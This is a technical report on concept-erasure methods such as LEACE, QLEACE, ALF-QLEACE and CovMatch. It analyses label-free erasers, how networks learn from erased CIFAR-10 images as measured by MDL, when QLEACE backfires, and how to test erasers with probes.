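In the earlier example with the narrow class N(0, 1) and the wide class N(0, 4), the best guess is "narrow" when |x| < 1.36. The eraser multiplies those points by 1.5 and all others by 0.75, the factors QLEACE uses for the narrow and wide classes. The narrow class ends up with variance 1.23 and the wide class with 2.74, instead of 2.25 each.

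The variances don't match because the classifier's mistakes depend on where a point lies. It sends exactly the outlying points of the narrow class through the wide map, which shrinks them, and the central points of the wide class through the narrow map. After the edit, the best attacker guesses "narrow" when the edited value is below 1.29 in absolute value, and is right 63.0% of the time, compared with 66.1% before the edit. Accuracy drops only because the two maps happen to send some points from inside the classifier's threshold and some from outside it to the same values.

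A softer version weights the maps by the class probabilities:

$$r(x) = \sum_{i=1}^k P(Z=i\mid X=x)\,T_i(x)$$

This has some appeal because, of all functions of X, it is the closest to QLEACE's output in mean squared distance. But it does worse in the example. The variances are 1.15 and 3.02, and the map is strictly increasing, so an attacker can undo it and the best accuracy stays at exactly 66.1%.

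Erasing with predicted labels matches the class means and covariances well only if the classifier is nearly always right, as it might be for clear photographs. The eraser is then almost the same as QLEACE and leaves the same traces of the class maps in its output. When X contains little information about the label, there is little to erase, and the eraser often applies the wrong class's map.

### The smallest edit that uses only X

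For means alone, EleutherAI solved the label-free problem completely. Its *free-form LEACE* is the function of X, of any shape, that gives all classes the same mean with the smallest expected squared change:

$$r(x) = x - \Sigma_{XZ}\,\Sigma_{ff}^{+}\,\big(f(x)-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big), \qquad f(x)=\mathbb{E}[Z\mid X=x]$$

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities at x, and Σ_ff is the covariance of f(X). The formula is oracle LEACE with the label replaced by its probabilities. It works because any function of X has the same covariance with Z as with f(X), so it is enough to regress X on f(X) and keep the residual, plus a constant. If f is instead the best linear prediction of Z from x, the formula becomes ordinary LEACE.

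In the earlier example with classes N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), the free-form map is x − 1.817 tanh(x). Its expected squared change is 1.82, between oracle LEACE's 1 and ordinary LEACE's 2. The edited classes have equal means, and because they are mirror images, their variances match too. But outputs above 0.41 still indicate the class, because they come only from original values above about 2.18, which occur in 12% of N(1, 1) and less than 0.1% of N(−1, 1).

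In practice, f is hard to estimate. EleutherAI calls this a non-trivial problem in high dimensions and suggests training a neural network to do it when the dataset is large. Putting a poor estimate of f straight into the formula would leave the class means unequal. Replacing Σ_ff with the covariance between the estimate and Z makes the means equal on the fitting data, as long as that matrix is invertible on the relevant directions.

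Free-form LEACE does not change the narrow and wide classes because their means are already equal. A search for this report found no published quadratic counterpart. The closest results solve related problems. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) turns fair prediction without the sensitive attribute into a barycenter problem, but it outputs a prediction, not an edited representation. The complete eraser in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* assumes that X takes finitely many values, and their distribution may be hard to estimate from little data.

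For the narrow and wide classes, though, the quadratic problem is simple enough to solve directly. The following calculation is this reference's own. Let g(x) be the probability of the narrow class at x minus that of the wide class. A Lagrange multiplier a for the constraint of equal variances leads to a separate problem at each x, which is to choose r to minimize (r − x)² − a g(x) r². The solution is

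$$r(x) = \frac{x}{1-a\,g(x)}$$

At a ≈ 2.158 both classes have variance 1.50, and the expected squared edit is 1.00, four times that of QLEACE. The map sends 0.4 to 1.18, 0.8 to 1.54, 2.4 to 1.02 and 6 to 1.90. It pushes most points of each sign towards a similar value and folds the line over itself. No label-free function matches the class means and variances with a smaller expected squared edit, but the best attacker identifies the class correctly about 62% of the time because the edited classes aren't Gaussian.

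A cruder function, which replaces x with 1.197 times its sign, does far better. It erases the class entirely, since x is positive half the time in both classes, and its expected squared edit is 1.07.

| Eraser | Expected squared edit | Variance, narrow and wide | Best attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00, 4.00 | 66.1% |
| QLEACE, with true labels | 0.25 | 2.25, 2.25 | 50% |
| Map of the likelier class | 0.22 | 1.23, 2.74 | 63.0% |
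| Maps weighted by probability | 0.09 | 1.15, 3.02 | 66.1% |
| Smallest label-free edit matching both moments | 1.00 | 1.50, 1.50 | 62% |
| 1.197 × sign of x | 1.07 | 1.43, 1.43 | 50% |
| Constant (the only exact affine eraser) | 2.50 | 0, 0 | 50% |

The sign function works here only because both classes are symmetric about zero. In many dimensions, the formula for r(x) would need a matrix instead of the scalar a, and good estimates of the class probabilities at every x. Someone with those estimates already has the attacker's best classifier, and might do better to aim for full independence.

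### Projecting out the worst directions

Most label-free methods match the classes only approximately. They find directions in which the class covariances differ a lot and remove those directions from every point.

The idea predates QLEACE and appeared in work on *fair PCA*, which compresses data to a few dimensions while hiding a demographic attribute. (Ordinary PCA, principal component analysis, keeps the directions with the most variance.) *Fast and Efficient MMD-based Fair PCA via Optimization over Stiefel Manifold* (2021) describes Olfat and Aswani's 2019 method as including a constraint that the covariance difference vanish after the projection. Exact matching may be impossible, so the method allows some slack. It finds the projection by semidefinite programming, which is slow. When Kleindessner and colleagues ran the method on 100-dimensional data, it took more than 2,000 seconds.

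Their own method needs only eigenvectors, and took under half a second with 800 dimensions. It removes the mean difference, discards the eigenvectors of the covariance difference whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, and runs PCA on the rest. They tested it on Adult Income, a census dataset with 97 features, by compressing the data to ten dimensions and training a kernel support vector machine, a nonlinear classifier, on the result. When the projection matched only the means, the classifier's rates of positive predictions for the two groups differed by 0.16. Also discarding half of the eigenvectors before PCA lowered this gap to 0.09, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 86.9%, and the share of the data's variance retained after compression fell from 19.6% to 12.8%.

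Lee, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis*, fix in advance the number of directions to remove, so that their problem always has a solution. They also warn that it is easy to write code that ranks eigenvalues by signed value instead of absolute value. If the difference matrix is diag(−2, 1, 4) and two directions must be removed, they should be the first and third, but ranking by signed value selects the second and third.

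*ALF-QLEACE*, the approximate label-free version of QLEACE by Quirke and Belrose, handles any number of classes. It starts with LEACE to match the means, and then removes one direction at a time:

```
input: labelled fitting data with mean μ, number of rounds s
fit LEACE and apply it to the fitting data
compute the covariance Σ_i of each class in the LEACE output
P ← I
repeat s times:
    C ← average of the Σ_i
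    for each class i:
        find the eigenvalue of Σ_i − C largest in absolute value
        and its unit eigenvector u_i
    u ← the u_i whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value
    Q ← I − u uᵀ
    P ← Q P
    Σ_i ← Q Σ_i Q for every class i
return x ↦ μ + P(LEACE(x) − μ)
```

C is the plain average of the class covariances, whereas QLEACE uses the barycenter covariance. Subtracting μ and adding it back is a small addition here that keeps the edit from shifting the whole dataset. The projection can't increase any class's covariance difference, so extra rounds never undo earlier ones, but they do destroy more of the data. In Quirke and Belrose's sample picture of a ship, a projection of rank d − 15 makes the ship visibly harder to recognise.

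*CovMatch* is a simpler version for two classes. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) uses it as the second stage of a three-stage eraser called MANCE++. The first stage is LEACE, and the third is a loop of small edits guided by a neural network probe.

1. Apply LEACE, and compute Δ from the result.
2. Take the two eigenvectors of Δ whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.
3. Add the direction of any remaining difference between the class means, and make the columns orthonormal to get a matrix D.
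4. Replace every x with x − DDᵀx.

After LEACE, the difference in step 3 should be zero, so the projection should remove two directions. An implementation that rescales this difference to unit length before checking its size would turn rounding error into an arbitrary third direction. Lee and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by adding the mean direction only if some of it remains.

Class variances can differ along more than two axes, because Δ can have as many nonzero eigenvalues as there are dimensions. Avitan and colleagues are therefore wrong in general when they argue that, for a binary concept, the first two eigenvectors capture the axes along which the variances differ and later ones describe noise. In the earlier example with ten independent coordinates, CovMatch removes two of them, and the best attacker's accuracy falls only from 93.4% to 91.0%.

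The argument has more support as an observation about their data. They worked with about 7,000 examples in up to 5,376 dimensions, where sampling error would obscure small eigenvalues anyway, and removing three or more eigenvectors began to damage other concepts without reducing leakage further. How much leakage remained depended heavily on the concept. After LEACE and CovMatch, a newly trained nonlinear probe could barely detect sycophancy, with an accuracy of 56.3% against 56.0% for always guessing the more common class. Its accuracy was still 14.8 percentage points above the corresponding baseline for gender and 11.5 points above it for safety. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining leakage came from small covariance differences across many directions and how much from differences in higher moments, so it is hard to say how much a better quadratic eraser would have helped.

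### Is the top singular vector the best one to remove?

Quirke and Belrose claim that the best single direction to remove is the top singular vector of a class's covariance difference. (For a symmetric matrix, this is the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value.) The two-dimensional example with covariances diag(4, 1) and the same ellipse rotated by 45 degrees is enough to test this. There

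$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&-1.5\\-1.5&-1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues 2.12 and −2.12. Removing either eigenvector leaves the other, along which the class variances are 3.56 and 1.44. The gap is still 2.12, as large as before, and an attacker who sees only this coordinate is right 60.8% of the time, down from 65.5%.

Another option is to keep the direction (1 + √2, 1), which lies halfway between the long axes of the two ellipses. Both classes have variance 3.56 along it, so the gap is zero, and because the classes are Gaussian, the attacker's accuracy falls to 50%. This also removes just one dimension, so the claim is false in general, according to this reference's own check.

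The mistake seems to come from applying a theorem about subtraction to a projection. Truncating a matrix's singular value decomposition gives the best low-rank approximation to that matrix, which determines the best rank-one matrix to subtract from Δ. A projection instead acts on Δ from both sides, and can mix a positive eigenvalue with a negative one so that they cancel, as in the pairing argument above.

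For two classes, let Δ be the difference between their covariance matrices. If the two eigenvalues of Δ with the largest absolute values have the same sign, removing the eigenvector of the larger one leaves the smallest maximum variance gap that removing a single direction can achieve. This follows from Cauchy's interlacing theorem, which limits how far removing one dimension can move a symmetric matrix's eigenvalues. If the two eigenvalues have opposite signs, α and −β with unit eigenvectors u and w, removing the direction √α u − √β w eliminates both, and the largest remaining gap is the absolute value of the third eigenvalue. If Δ has p positive and q negative eigenvalues, reducing it to zero takes p + q dimensions when eigenvectors are removed one at a time. Pairing them requires only max(p, q), which can be half as many.

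This makes a better version of CovMatch possible. If Δ has two large positive and two large negative eigenvalues, erasing two well-chosen directions removes all four. With estimated covariances, the cancellation will be imperfect. I found no published experiment on this variant.

### Units, and what fills the gap

How well a Gaussian attacker can identify the class from a coordinate depends on the ratio of the class variances, not their difference. Suppose one coordinate has variance 100 in the first class and 110 in the second, and another has variance 0.01 in the first class and 0.04 in the second. ALF-QLEACE and CovMatch both rank the first coordinate as far worse, because its variances differ by 10 and the other's by 0.03. But a probe can identify the class only 51.2% of the time from the first coordinate, compared with 66.1% from the second.

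Whitening the data with the average covariance of the classes before computing Δ removes the dependence on units. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) studies a related problem with linear concepts. People sometimes treat the number of directions that an iterative eraser removes before it stops as the size of a concept. In one of the paper's examples, this number is either two or eight depending on the coordinates if the eraser measures distance in the ordinary way, but always two if it uses the covariance. However, whitening also magnifies directions with little variance, where estimates of the covariance are least reliable.

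Once the directions to discard are fixed, the eraser must still replace the components along them, and a projection replaces them with a constant. The choice of replacement doesn't affect leakage. If two matrices discard the same directions, an invertible map turns the output of one into the output of the other, so a sufficiently flexible attacker does equally well on both. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves a corresponding result for linear predictors refitted after the edit.

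The choice does affect the size of the edit. If the columns of V span the directions to keep, the smallest expected squared edit comes from predicting the discarded part from the kept part by linear regression:

$$r(x) = \mu + \Sigma_X V\,(V^\top\Sigma_X V)^{-1}V^\top(x-\mu)$$

The same trick makes LEACE's edit smaller than a plain projection's, but neither ALF-QLEACE nor CovMatch uses it in its second step. A smaller edit would probably help a frozen model, since the edited vectors stay closer to those it learned from.

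Sampling error also affects label-free erasers. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* reports that removing one direction estimated from a sample can leave a newly trained attacker with substantial access to the concept, even when removing the true direction would have been enough. This failure is milder than QLEACE's because it leaves existing information in place without adding any.

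### Editing a fixed dataset directly

Quirke and Belrose also tried a method with no formula for the eraser at all. They treat every pixel of every training image as a number to optimize, starting from the original images, and use a standard gradient-based optimizer (L-BFGS) to minimize the sum of three terms:

- the average squared distance between each class mean and the overall mean
- the average squared distance between each class covariance and the overall covariance
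- the squared distance between the edited images and the originals.

They tune the weights until almost no quadratic information about the class remains. Each pixel is the output of a sigmoid, whose limited range keeps the edited values between 0 and 255. People can still easily identify the edited pictures.

For CIFAR-10's training set, this means optimizing about 154 million numbers. The method produces only an edited dataset, so there is no eraser to apply to new images. It also requires a label for every image, so it can't be used where labels are missing.

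Quirke and Belrose count it among the approximate methods that avoid adding label information. The limits on pixel values prevent one leak, since no image can end up outside the normal range, but the method doesn't rule out the others. Without those limits, its best possible solution is a separate affine map for each class, just as in QLEACE. This follows from Gelbrich's bound, which applies because the first two terms depend on the edited data only through the class means and covariances. On the earlier four-value data, heavy weights on those terms would lead to nearly the same multipliers as QLEACE, and the values would again reveal the class. With pixel limits, or an optimizer that stops early, the outcome is harder to predict, and only a test on the edited data can show whether the class still leaks.

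In the table, "exactly" applies to the distribution that the means and covariances come from, and s is the number of rounds of ALF-QLEACE. All the methods need labels for fitting, so the second column refers only to labels for the points being edited.

| Method | Needs each point's label | Means matched | Covariances matched | Dimensions lost | Can add label information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
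| LEACE | No | Exactly | No | Up to k − 1 | No |
| Oracle LEACE | Yes | Exactly | No | None | Yes |
| Free-form LEACE | No | Exactly, if the class probabilities are right | No | None in general, but it can fold points together | No |
| QLEACE | Yes | Exactly | Exactly | None | Yes |
| QLEACE maps with predicted or weighted labels | No | Not in general | Not in general | None in general | No |
| Exact projection, two classes | No | Exactly | Exactly | At least max(p, q) | No |
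| ALF-QLEACE | No | Exactly | Partly | Up to k − 1 + s | No |
| LEACE and CovMatch, two classes | No | Exactly | Partly | Up to 3 | No |
| Gradient-based editing, fixed dataset only | Yes | Nearly | Nearly | None in general | Yes |

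## Networks trained on erased images

Experiments can show whether a real network uses the information that an eraser leaves behind or adds. Quirke and Belrose trained several kinds of image classifier from scratch on pictures edited with LEACE, QLEACE, ALF-QLEACE and the gradient-based method. The concept label was the picture's class, so each eraser targeted what the network was trained to predict.

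### Can networks learn without means and covariances?

The experiments concern the *distributional simplicity bias*, the hypothesis that networks learn to use simple statistics of their training data, such as means and covariances, before higher moments. Belrose and other colleagues had tested it in 2024 with synthetic images that matched the low-order statistics of the real ones and were otherwise as random as possible. Networks became good at classifying these images early in training but later lost the ability.

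Quirke and Belrose reversed this experiment by erasing the class differences in low-order statistics. If networks rely on differences in means and covariances to start learning, erasing those differences should slow learning even when people can still recognise the pictures.

### Measuring how hard a dataset is to learn

The main measure is *prequential minimum description length* (MDL), which treats learning as a way to compress labels. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the images, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels one at a time. Before each one, both train the same network on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next. A label that the network gave probability p costs −log p to send, so a network that learns quickly produces a short message. For N images the total length is

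$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} -\log p_n(z_{n+1}\mid x_{n+1})$$

where p_n is the network's prediction after training on the first n examples. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, call this sum the cumulative next-step log-loss.

On average, each term equals the network's cross-entropy on new images after training on n examples. MDL is therefore the area under the curve of validation loss plotted against training set size. A higher MDL means the network needs more examples to reach a given loss, or never reaches it.

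MDL and final loss can rank two networks differently. Suppose there are 50,000 images in ten equally common classes. A network with a loss of 1 nat (the unit for natural logarithms) at every training-set size has an MDL of 50,000 nats. A second network performs at chance, with a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.303 nats per image, until it has 25,000 examples, and then its loss drops to 0.1. Its MDL is higher, at about 60,000 nats, although its final loss is ten times lower. Quirke and Belrose report final loss as well as MDL for this reason among others, and the two measures do diverge in one of their architectures.

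### Datasets, networks and training

They used three image datasets. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, SVHN contains house numbers from Google Street View, and CIFARNet is a photograph dataset from the 2024 work. On all three they trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are fully connected networks, and LeNets, which are small convolutional networks, with matching numbers of parameters. On CIFAR-10 alone they also trained two modern architectures, the convolutional network ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2, which divides the image into patches and combines them with attention.

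The researchers varied the width and depth of the networks and averaged MDL over five random seeds. A wide network can learn slowly just because its learning rate suits a narrow one, so they used maximal update parametrization, which lets settings tuned on narrow networks carry over to wide ones. Their optimizer doesn't need a training length fixed in advance, so each network could train until its loss stopped improving.

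The training images were also cropped and flipped at random. If the classes have equal means and covariances before this step, they still do afterwards, because each crop or flip is linear and chosen without looking at the label.

The description of the experiments doesn't specify how the validation images were edited. With QLEACE, it matters whether those images were used to fit the maps. If the maps were fitted to the training images alone, they would distort new images badly, because CIFAR-10 has so few training images per dimension. This distortion could account for some of the extra validation loss after QLEACE.

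### Results on normalised CIFAR-10

The most complete results are for a version of CIFAR-10 in which Quirke and Belrose rescaled each pixel and colour channel to mean 0 and variance 1 before erasure. All the networks are at their base sizes.

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 ± 0.05 | 8.49 ± 0.10 | 8.94 ± 0.14 | 10.02 ± 0.08 | 11.41 ± 0.00 |
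| LeNet | 5.62 ± 0.02 | 6.59 ± 0.28 | 6.83 ± 0.11 | 8.71 ± 0.09 | 8.68 ± 0.24 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 ± 0.09 | 5.20 ± 0.15 | 4.92 ± 0.05 | 5.37 ± 0.02 | 1.67 ± 0.20 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 ± 0.03 | 9.00 ± 0.13 | 8.67 ± 1.20 | 9.29 ± 0.06 | 9.08 ± 0.13 |

These numbers must be total MDLs. The original caption labels them as increases in MDL, but the increase for unedited images would be zero. The table doesn't give a unit or specify whether the ± figures are standard deviations across seeds or standard errors of the mean.

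The scores appear to be in units of 10,000 nats. Blind guessing on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gives a total loss of about 115,000 nats, or 11.51 in that unit. The MLP scores 11.41 on QLEACE images, with no visible variation between seeds, as expected if the network learned almost nothing. The unit is inferred from these numbers, but percentage changes don't depend on it.

LEACE raises the MLP's MDL by 19%, LeNet's by 17% and Swin's by 10%. These are large effects for an edit that removes at most nine of the 3,072 dimensions. A fully connected network could still use all the information in the other dimensions, so the increase in MDL suggests that networks rely heavily on class means while learning, which supports the simplicity bias.

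In all their experiments, Quirke and Belrose find that LEACE raises both MDL and final loss, by about the same amount across architectures, widths and depths. Widening a network beyond roughly 500 to 1,000 neurons didn't lower its MDL, with or without LEACE. They infer from this that LEACE would slow learning even in infinitely wide networks, which is an extrapolation from the finite widths they tried.

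The results on normalised images don't fit the claim of equal effects. LEACE raises ConvNeXt's MDL by only 2%, and this difference of 0.11 is too small to separate from the variation between seeds under either reading of the ± figures. LEACE may reliably hinder learning in simple networks but have only a weak effect on a modern convolutional network trained on normalised images.

QLEACE has a much larger effect on the simpler networks, raising the MLP's MDL by 60% and LeNet's by 54%. It tends to affect MLPs with ReLU activations more when they are deep, and those with GELU or SwiGLU activations more when they are shallow.

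The gradient-based method gives perhaps the best evidence on whether networks can learn without quadratic information. It raises ConvNeXt's MDL by only 6%, although Quirke and Belrose tuned it until almost no quadratic information about the class remained. If it left no artificial traces of the label, ConvNeXt can learn the classes almost as easily from higher-order patterns. The MLP's MDL rises by 40%, so it depends far more on quadratic information.

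The MLP still does better on images edited by the gradient-based method than on QLEACE images, and Quirke and Belrose suspect that the gradient-based method leaves some quadratic information behind. Comparing the sizes of the two edits is one way to check. QLEACE is the smallest edit that matches the means and covariances exactly, so if the gradient-based edit is smaller, it must leave some differences in the means or covariances. Quirke and Belrose show that a picture of a ship is easier to recognise after the gradient-based edit, but an image can stay recognisable even when the edit is large in squared distance.

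### Backfiring

QLEACE cuts ConvNeXt's MDL by 67%, from 5.09 to 1.67, which is far more than the variation between seeds. If the unit is 10,000 nats, the network can't still have been guessing blindly once it was trained on more than about 7,250 images, even if its loss was zero at all larger training-set sizes. In that case, it must have learned to predict the class from the edited images using a small part of the dataset.

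Backfiring appears late in training. For roughly the first 16 epochs (passes through the training set), both modern architectures learn more slowly on QLEACE images than on images edited in any other way. Then the loss drops sharply and ends up below its final value on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose attribute this to the networks learning to use the label information that the class maps add to higher-order statistics. The sudden drop to this level fits their explanation, since a network that was only recovering weak natural patterns would be unlikely to outperform one trained on unedited images.

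With Swin, QLEACE backfires in the final loss but not in the MDL. The MDL is 11% higher than without any edit and nearly the same as with LEACE. Quirke and Belrose attribute the high MDL to the long stretch of high loss early in training. But they define MDL using the loss after training at each dataset size, so a slow start on the full dataset doesn't raise it directly. The two are probably connected because Swin needs many images to learn the added information, so networks trained on smaller sets never reach the drop in loss.

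These low losses were measured on edited images. A network that has learned to recognise traces of the class maps wouldn't find them in an ordinary photograph, so backfiring doesn't make QLEACE useful for training better classifiers.

Backfiring also occurs outside modern architectures. Quirke and Belrose report it in all the two- and three-layer MLPs they trained on CIFARNet, although they mention only "some model dimensions" in the caption of the corresponding plot. These statements can both be true if MLPs of other depths didn't backfire. In their abstract, however, they describe QLEACE as consistently slowing learning in feedforward networks, which gives the impression that these networks don't backfire.

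It isn't clear why some networks can use the added information. Convolution alone doesn't explain it, since LeNet is convolutional and QLEACE makes CIFAR-10 much harder for it. Architecture alone doesn't explain it either, since erasure backfires with MLPs on CIFARNet but apparently not on CIFAR-10. The comparison between ConvNeXt and Swin is also uneven, because ConvNeXt used patches one pixel wide and Swin used two-pixel patches. A network that processes single pixels might detect unusual pixel values sooner, but the experiments don't test this.

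### Why removing information can speed up learning

In most of Quirke and Belrose's experiments, ALF-QLEACE made the data easier to learn. This is unexpected, because it removes further directions after LEACE and so should make learning at least as hard as LEACE alone does. On normalised images, ConvNeXt's MDL is 5.09 with no edit, 5.20 with LEACE and 4.92 with ALF-QLEACE.

This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because MDL measures how easily a network learns from limited data. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) distinguish MDL from mutual information using the same curve of loss against dataset size. Mutual information corresponds to the loss with infinite training data, at the far end of the curve, while MDL is the area under the part that a finite dataset covers. An eraser can lower the rest of the curve even if it raises the far end or leaves it unchanged.

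An eraser can make classes easier to learn without adding information, by removing variation that makes the useful features hard to find. For example, two equally common classes follow N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) in one coordinate, and 1,000 other coordinates contain independent standard Gaussian noise unrelated to the class. A classifier estimates the difference between the class means from labelled examples and scores new points along that direction. With 100 examples it is right only about 62% of the time, because small estimation errors in the 1,000 useless coordinates add up. With 10,000 examples it reaches about 83%, close to the best possible 84%. If an eraser deletes the useless coordinates, the classifier reaches about 84% with just 100 examples.

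The directions that ALF-QLEACE removes carry some information about the class, because the classes have different variances along them. But a network that relies mostly on other patterns may lose little from their removal and benefit from less irrelevant variation.

Quirke and Belrose similarly suggest that ALF-QLEACE acts as a form of data augmentation, because it removes directions of high variance and so partly evens out the covariance of the data. The method tends to choose such directions because it ranks directions by the absolute difference between class variances. It is closer to preprocessing than to augmentation, though, since it replaces each image with a single altered version, whereas augmentation usually adds altered copies to the training data.

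Quirke and Belrose tested this guess by normalising the pixels before erasure. If ALF-QLEACE helps networks learn by evening out the variances, normalising first should provide some of that help and shrink the method's advantage over LEACE. For the MLP, the advantage disappeared. Normalisation made the LEACE images so much easier to learn that their MDL fell below that of the ALF-QLEACE images, 8.49 against 8.94. ConvNeXt still learned more easily after ALF-QLEACE. Swin did too on average, but its results varied too much between seeds to be conclusive. Quirke and Belrose call the outcome ambiguous.

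The test was also weak. Normalising gives every pixel the same variance, but neighbouring pixels are still correlated, so a direction such as overall brightness has far more variance than most others. Whitening the images would equalise the variance in all directions. Another useful control would remove the same number of high-variance directions without using the labels to choose them. If this helped ConvNeXt as much as ALF-QLEACE did, the improvement would not be due to the class covariances.

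Quirke and Belrose extend the augmentation idea to the gradient-based method, which they say also gave convolutional networks a lower MDL than LEACE. In the normalised results, however, the gradient-based method has a higher MDL than LEACE in all four architectures.

### How much the experiments can support

In their conclusion, Quirke and Belrose urge caution, saying they observed backfiring in all their quadratic erasure methods. This contradicts their report that the gradient-based method raised MDL in every architecture without backfiring, and their argument that ALF-QLEACE can't backfire.

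Some of the confusion comes from the word "backfiring", which can mean either that erasure adds information about the label or that a network predicts the label better afterward. A label-free eraser can cause only the second. ConvNeXt may be a mild case, since its MDL was 5.09 before ALF-QLEACE and 4.92 after. The strength of this evidence depends on what the ± figures mean. If they are standard deviations over five seeds, the gap is nearly four times its standard error. If they are standard errors, the gap is less than twice its standard error, which is weak evidence. Either way, the gap is tiny compared with QLEACE's effect on the same network.

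All of these results come from one preprint. The earlier backfiring with oracle LEACE is consistent with them, but that evidence was preliminary and came from EleutherAI, Quirke and Belrose's group. As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication.

The experiments also don't show what would happen with a language model's internal activations. Activations generally lack the hard limits and whole-number values of pixels, so QLEACE might backfire less on them, but they can have thousands of dimensions, and errors in the estimated maps would leave traces of their own. The networks were trained from scratch on edited data, so the results don't test EleutherAI's suggestion that label-dependent erasure is safer with a frozen model. And because the class was both the concept to erase and the only prediction target, the experiments can't show how much other information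 each eraser preserves.

Avitan and colleagues tested the label-free approach in language models, comparing LEACE with and without CovMatch on three concepts in each of 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. After LEACE alone, the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe was on average 18.6 percentage points above that of always guessing the more common class. Adding CovMatch lowered this to 8.9 points and raised the number of model-concept pairs within half a point of that baseline from 5 to 16 out of 39.

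Avitan and colleagues also measured how well a probe could still predict a control concept, such as profession when the erased concept was gender. LEACE kept the loss of accuracy to at most one percentage point in 38 of the 39 cases, but the combination with the extra projection did so in only 30.

Removing covariance differences therefore made these concepts harder to recover, but it seems to have made images easier for ConvNeXt to learn. The two findings are compatible because the experiments differed. Avitan and colleagues measured accuracy at a single training-set size, using two-class concepts in vectors that a trained model had already organised, while Quirke and Belrose measured the whole learning curve on ten classes of raw images.

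## Testing an eraser with probes

A low probe score may mean that the eraser worked, or that the probe was too simple, had too little data or stopped training too early. Telling these explanations apart takes several kinds of probe and a set of comparison runs.

### The procedure

1. Split the labelled data into three parts, keeping related points together.
2. Fit the eraser on the first part, then leave it unchanged.
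3. Edit the other two parts. Train a new probe on the second, holding some of it back to choose the probe's settings and to decide when to stop.
4. Score the probe on the third part. Report its cross-entropy, accuracy and AUROC next to those of a constant prediction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with several random seeds, with each kind of probe, and for each control.

An eraser with settings to tune, such as shrinkage weights, needs a fourth part for that.

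The probe needs its own training data because the classes match by construction on the points used to fit the eraser. Suppose two equally common classes both have a true standard deviation of 1, but a small fitting set gives estimates of 0.8 and 1.2. QLEACE then multiplies the first class by 1.25 and the second by 0.83. This makes the standard deviations equal on the fitting points, so a quadratic probe trained on those points does no better than chance. On new points, the standard deviations are 1.25 and 0.83, and a probe trained on such points can reach 59.7% accuracy.

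Fitting the eraser on all the data before splitting it makes the probe score below chance. The eraser matches the class means over the whole dataset, so if a class lies slightly above the common mean in the probe's training half, it lies equally far below it in the test half. The probe therefore learns a rule that is backwards for the test half.

The test set also has to be large. Near 50% accuracy, it takes about 9,600 examples to measure accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. With 300 examples, the margin is almost six percentage points.

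### A ladder of probes

The first test is a linear probe, such as logistic regression. If the probe beats a constant prediction on new data after LEACE or QLEACE, the estimated class means are inaccurate or the code has a bug. If it doesn't, the class covariances may still differ.

The next test is a quadratic probe. The most direct version is logistic regression on the coordinates and all their pairwise products. For a 768-dimensional vector that makes about 296,000 features, so the probe needs strong regularisation or a lot of data. A smaller version learns a few dozen directions and uses the squares of the data's components along them. With 32 directions it has about 25,000 weights. Quadratic discriminant analysis estimates a mean and covariance for each class and compares the two Gaussian densities. It needs no gradient training, but it has to invert the covariances, so in high dimensions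 it works best on a small set of directions chosen using the probe's training data.

If a quadratic probe beats chance after QLEACE, the eraser has failed to remove information it is designed to remove. A result at chance mostly confirms that the estimates and the code are good, since quadratic guardedness already implies it, and is little evidence about how other probes would perform. On the earlier four-value data, for example, a quadratic probe trained after QLEACE does no better than a constant, although a small neural network could classify every point.

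The third rung is a probe that can respond to moments of every order, such as a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel or a multilayer perceptron (MLP). If the probe succeeds, the label is recoverable, but the information may have either survived from the original data or come from the class maps. If it fails, that is only weak evidence that the label is unrecoverable, because training can fail. An MLP can also miss a covariance difference that a quadratic probe finds, so it doesn't replace the lower rungs. The maps may leave very fine traces, so it is worth rescaling the inputs and trying several learning rates.

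The last probe to train is the architecture that will be used on the edited data, trained from scratch if that is how people will use it. If Quirke and Belrose had stopped at an MLP on normalised CIFAR-10, they would have missed the backfiring in ConvNeXt. Training also has to run long enough, since stopping after a few checks without improvement could have ended their runs before the loss dropped at around epoch 16.

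### Controls

Training the same probe on the same number of unedited points shows how much it could learn about the label before erasure, and whether the edit has made the label easier to predict.

Shuffling only the probe's training labels gives the range of scores produced by chance. To test a label-dependent eraser, one can instead shuffle the labels of the whole dataset before fitting the eraser, then use the shuffled labels to edit the points and train the probe. The shuffled classes all have the same distribution, so there is nothing to erase. If the probe still predicts the shuffled labels of new points, its predictions rely on sampling error in the class maps.

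One control is a random projection of equal rank. If an eraser removes 15 directions, the control is to remove 15 random ones and repeat the tests. In thousands of dimensions, random directions carry little of the variance, so a stricter control removes directions with about as much variance as the eraser removed. Quirke and Belrose show a picture of a ship after a random projection of the same rank as ALF-QLEACE, but they don't report training any networks on such images. QLEACE removes no dimensions, so it has no equivalent of this control.

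**True, predicted and random labels.** For a label-dependent eraser, the probe should be trained on points edited with their true labels, then scored on three versions of the test set, edited with true, predicted and random labels. The score with true labels measures leakage in the intended use. The score with predicted labels shows what happens when the true ones are missing. An attacker would then see data edited with predicted labels, so the probe should also be trained on such data.

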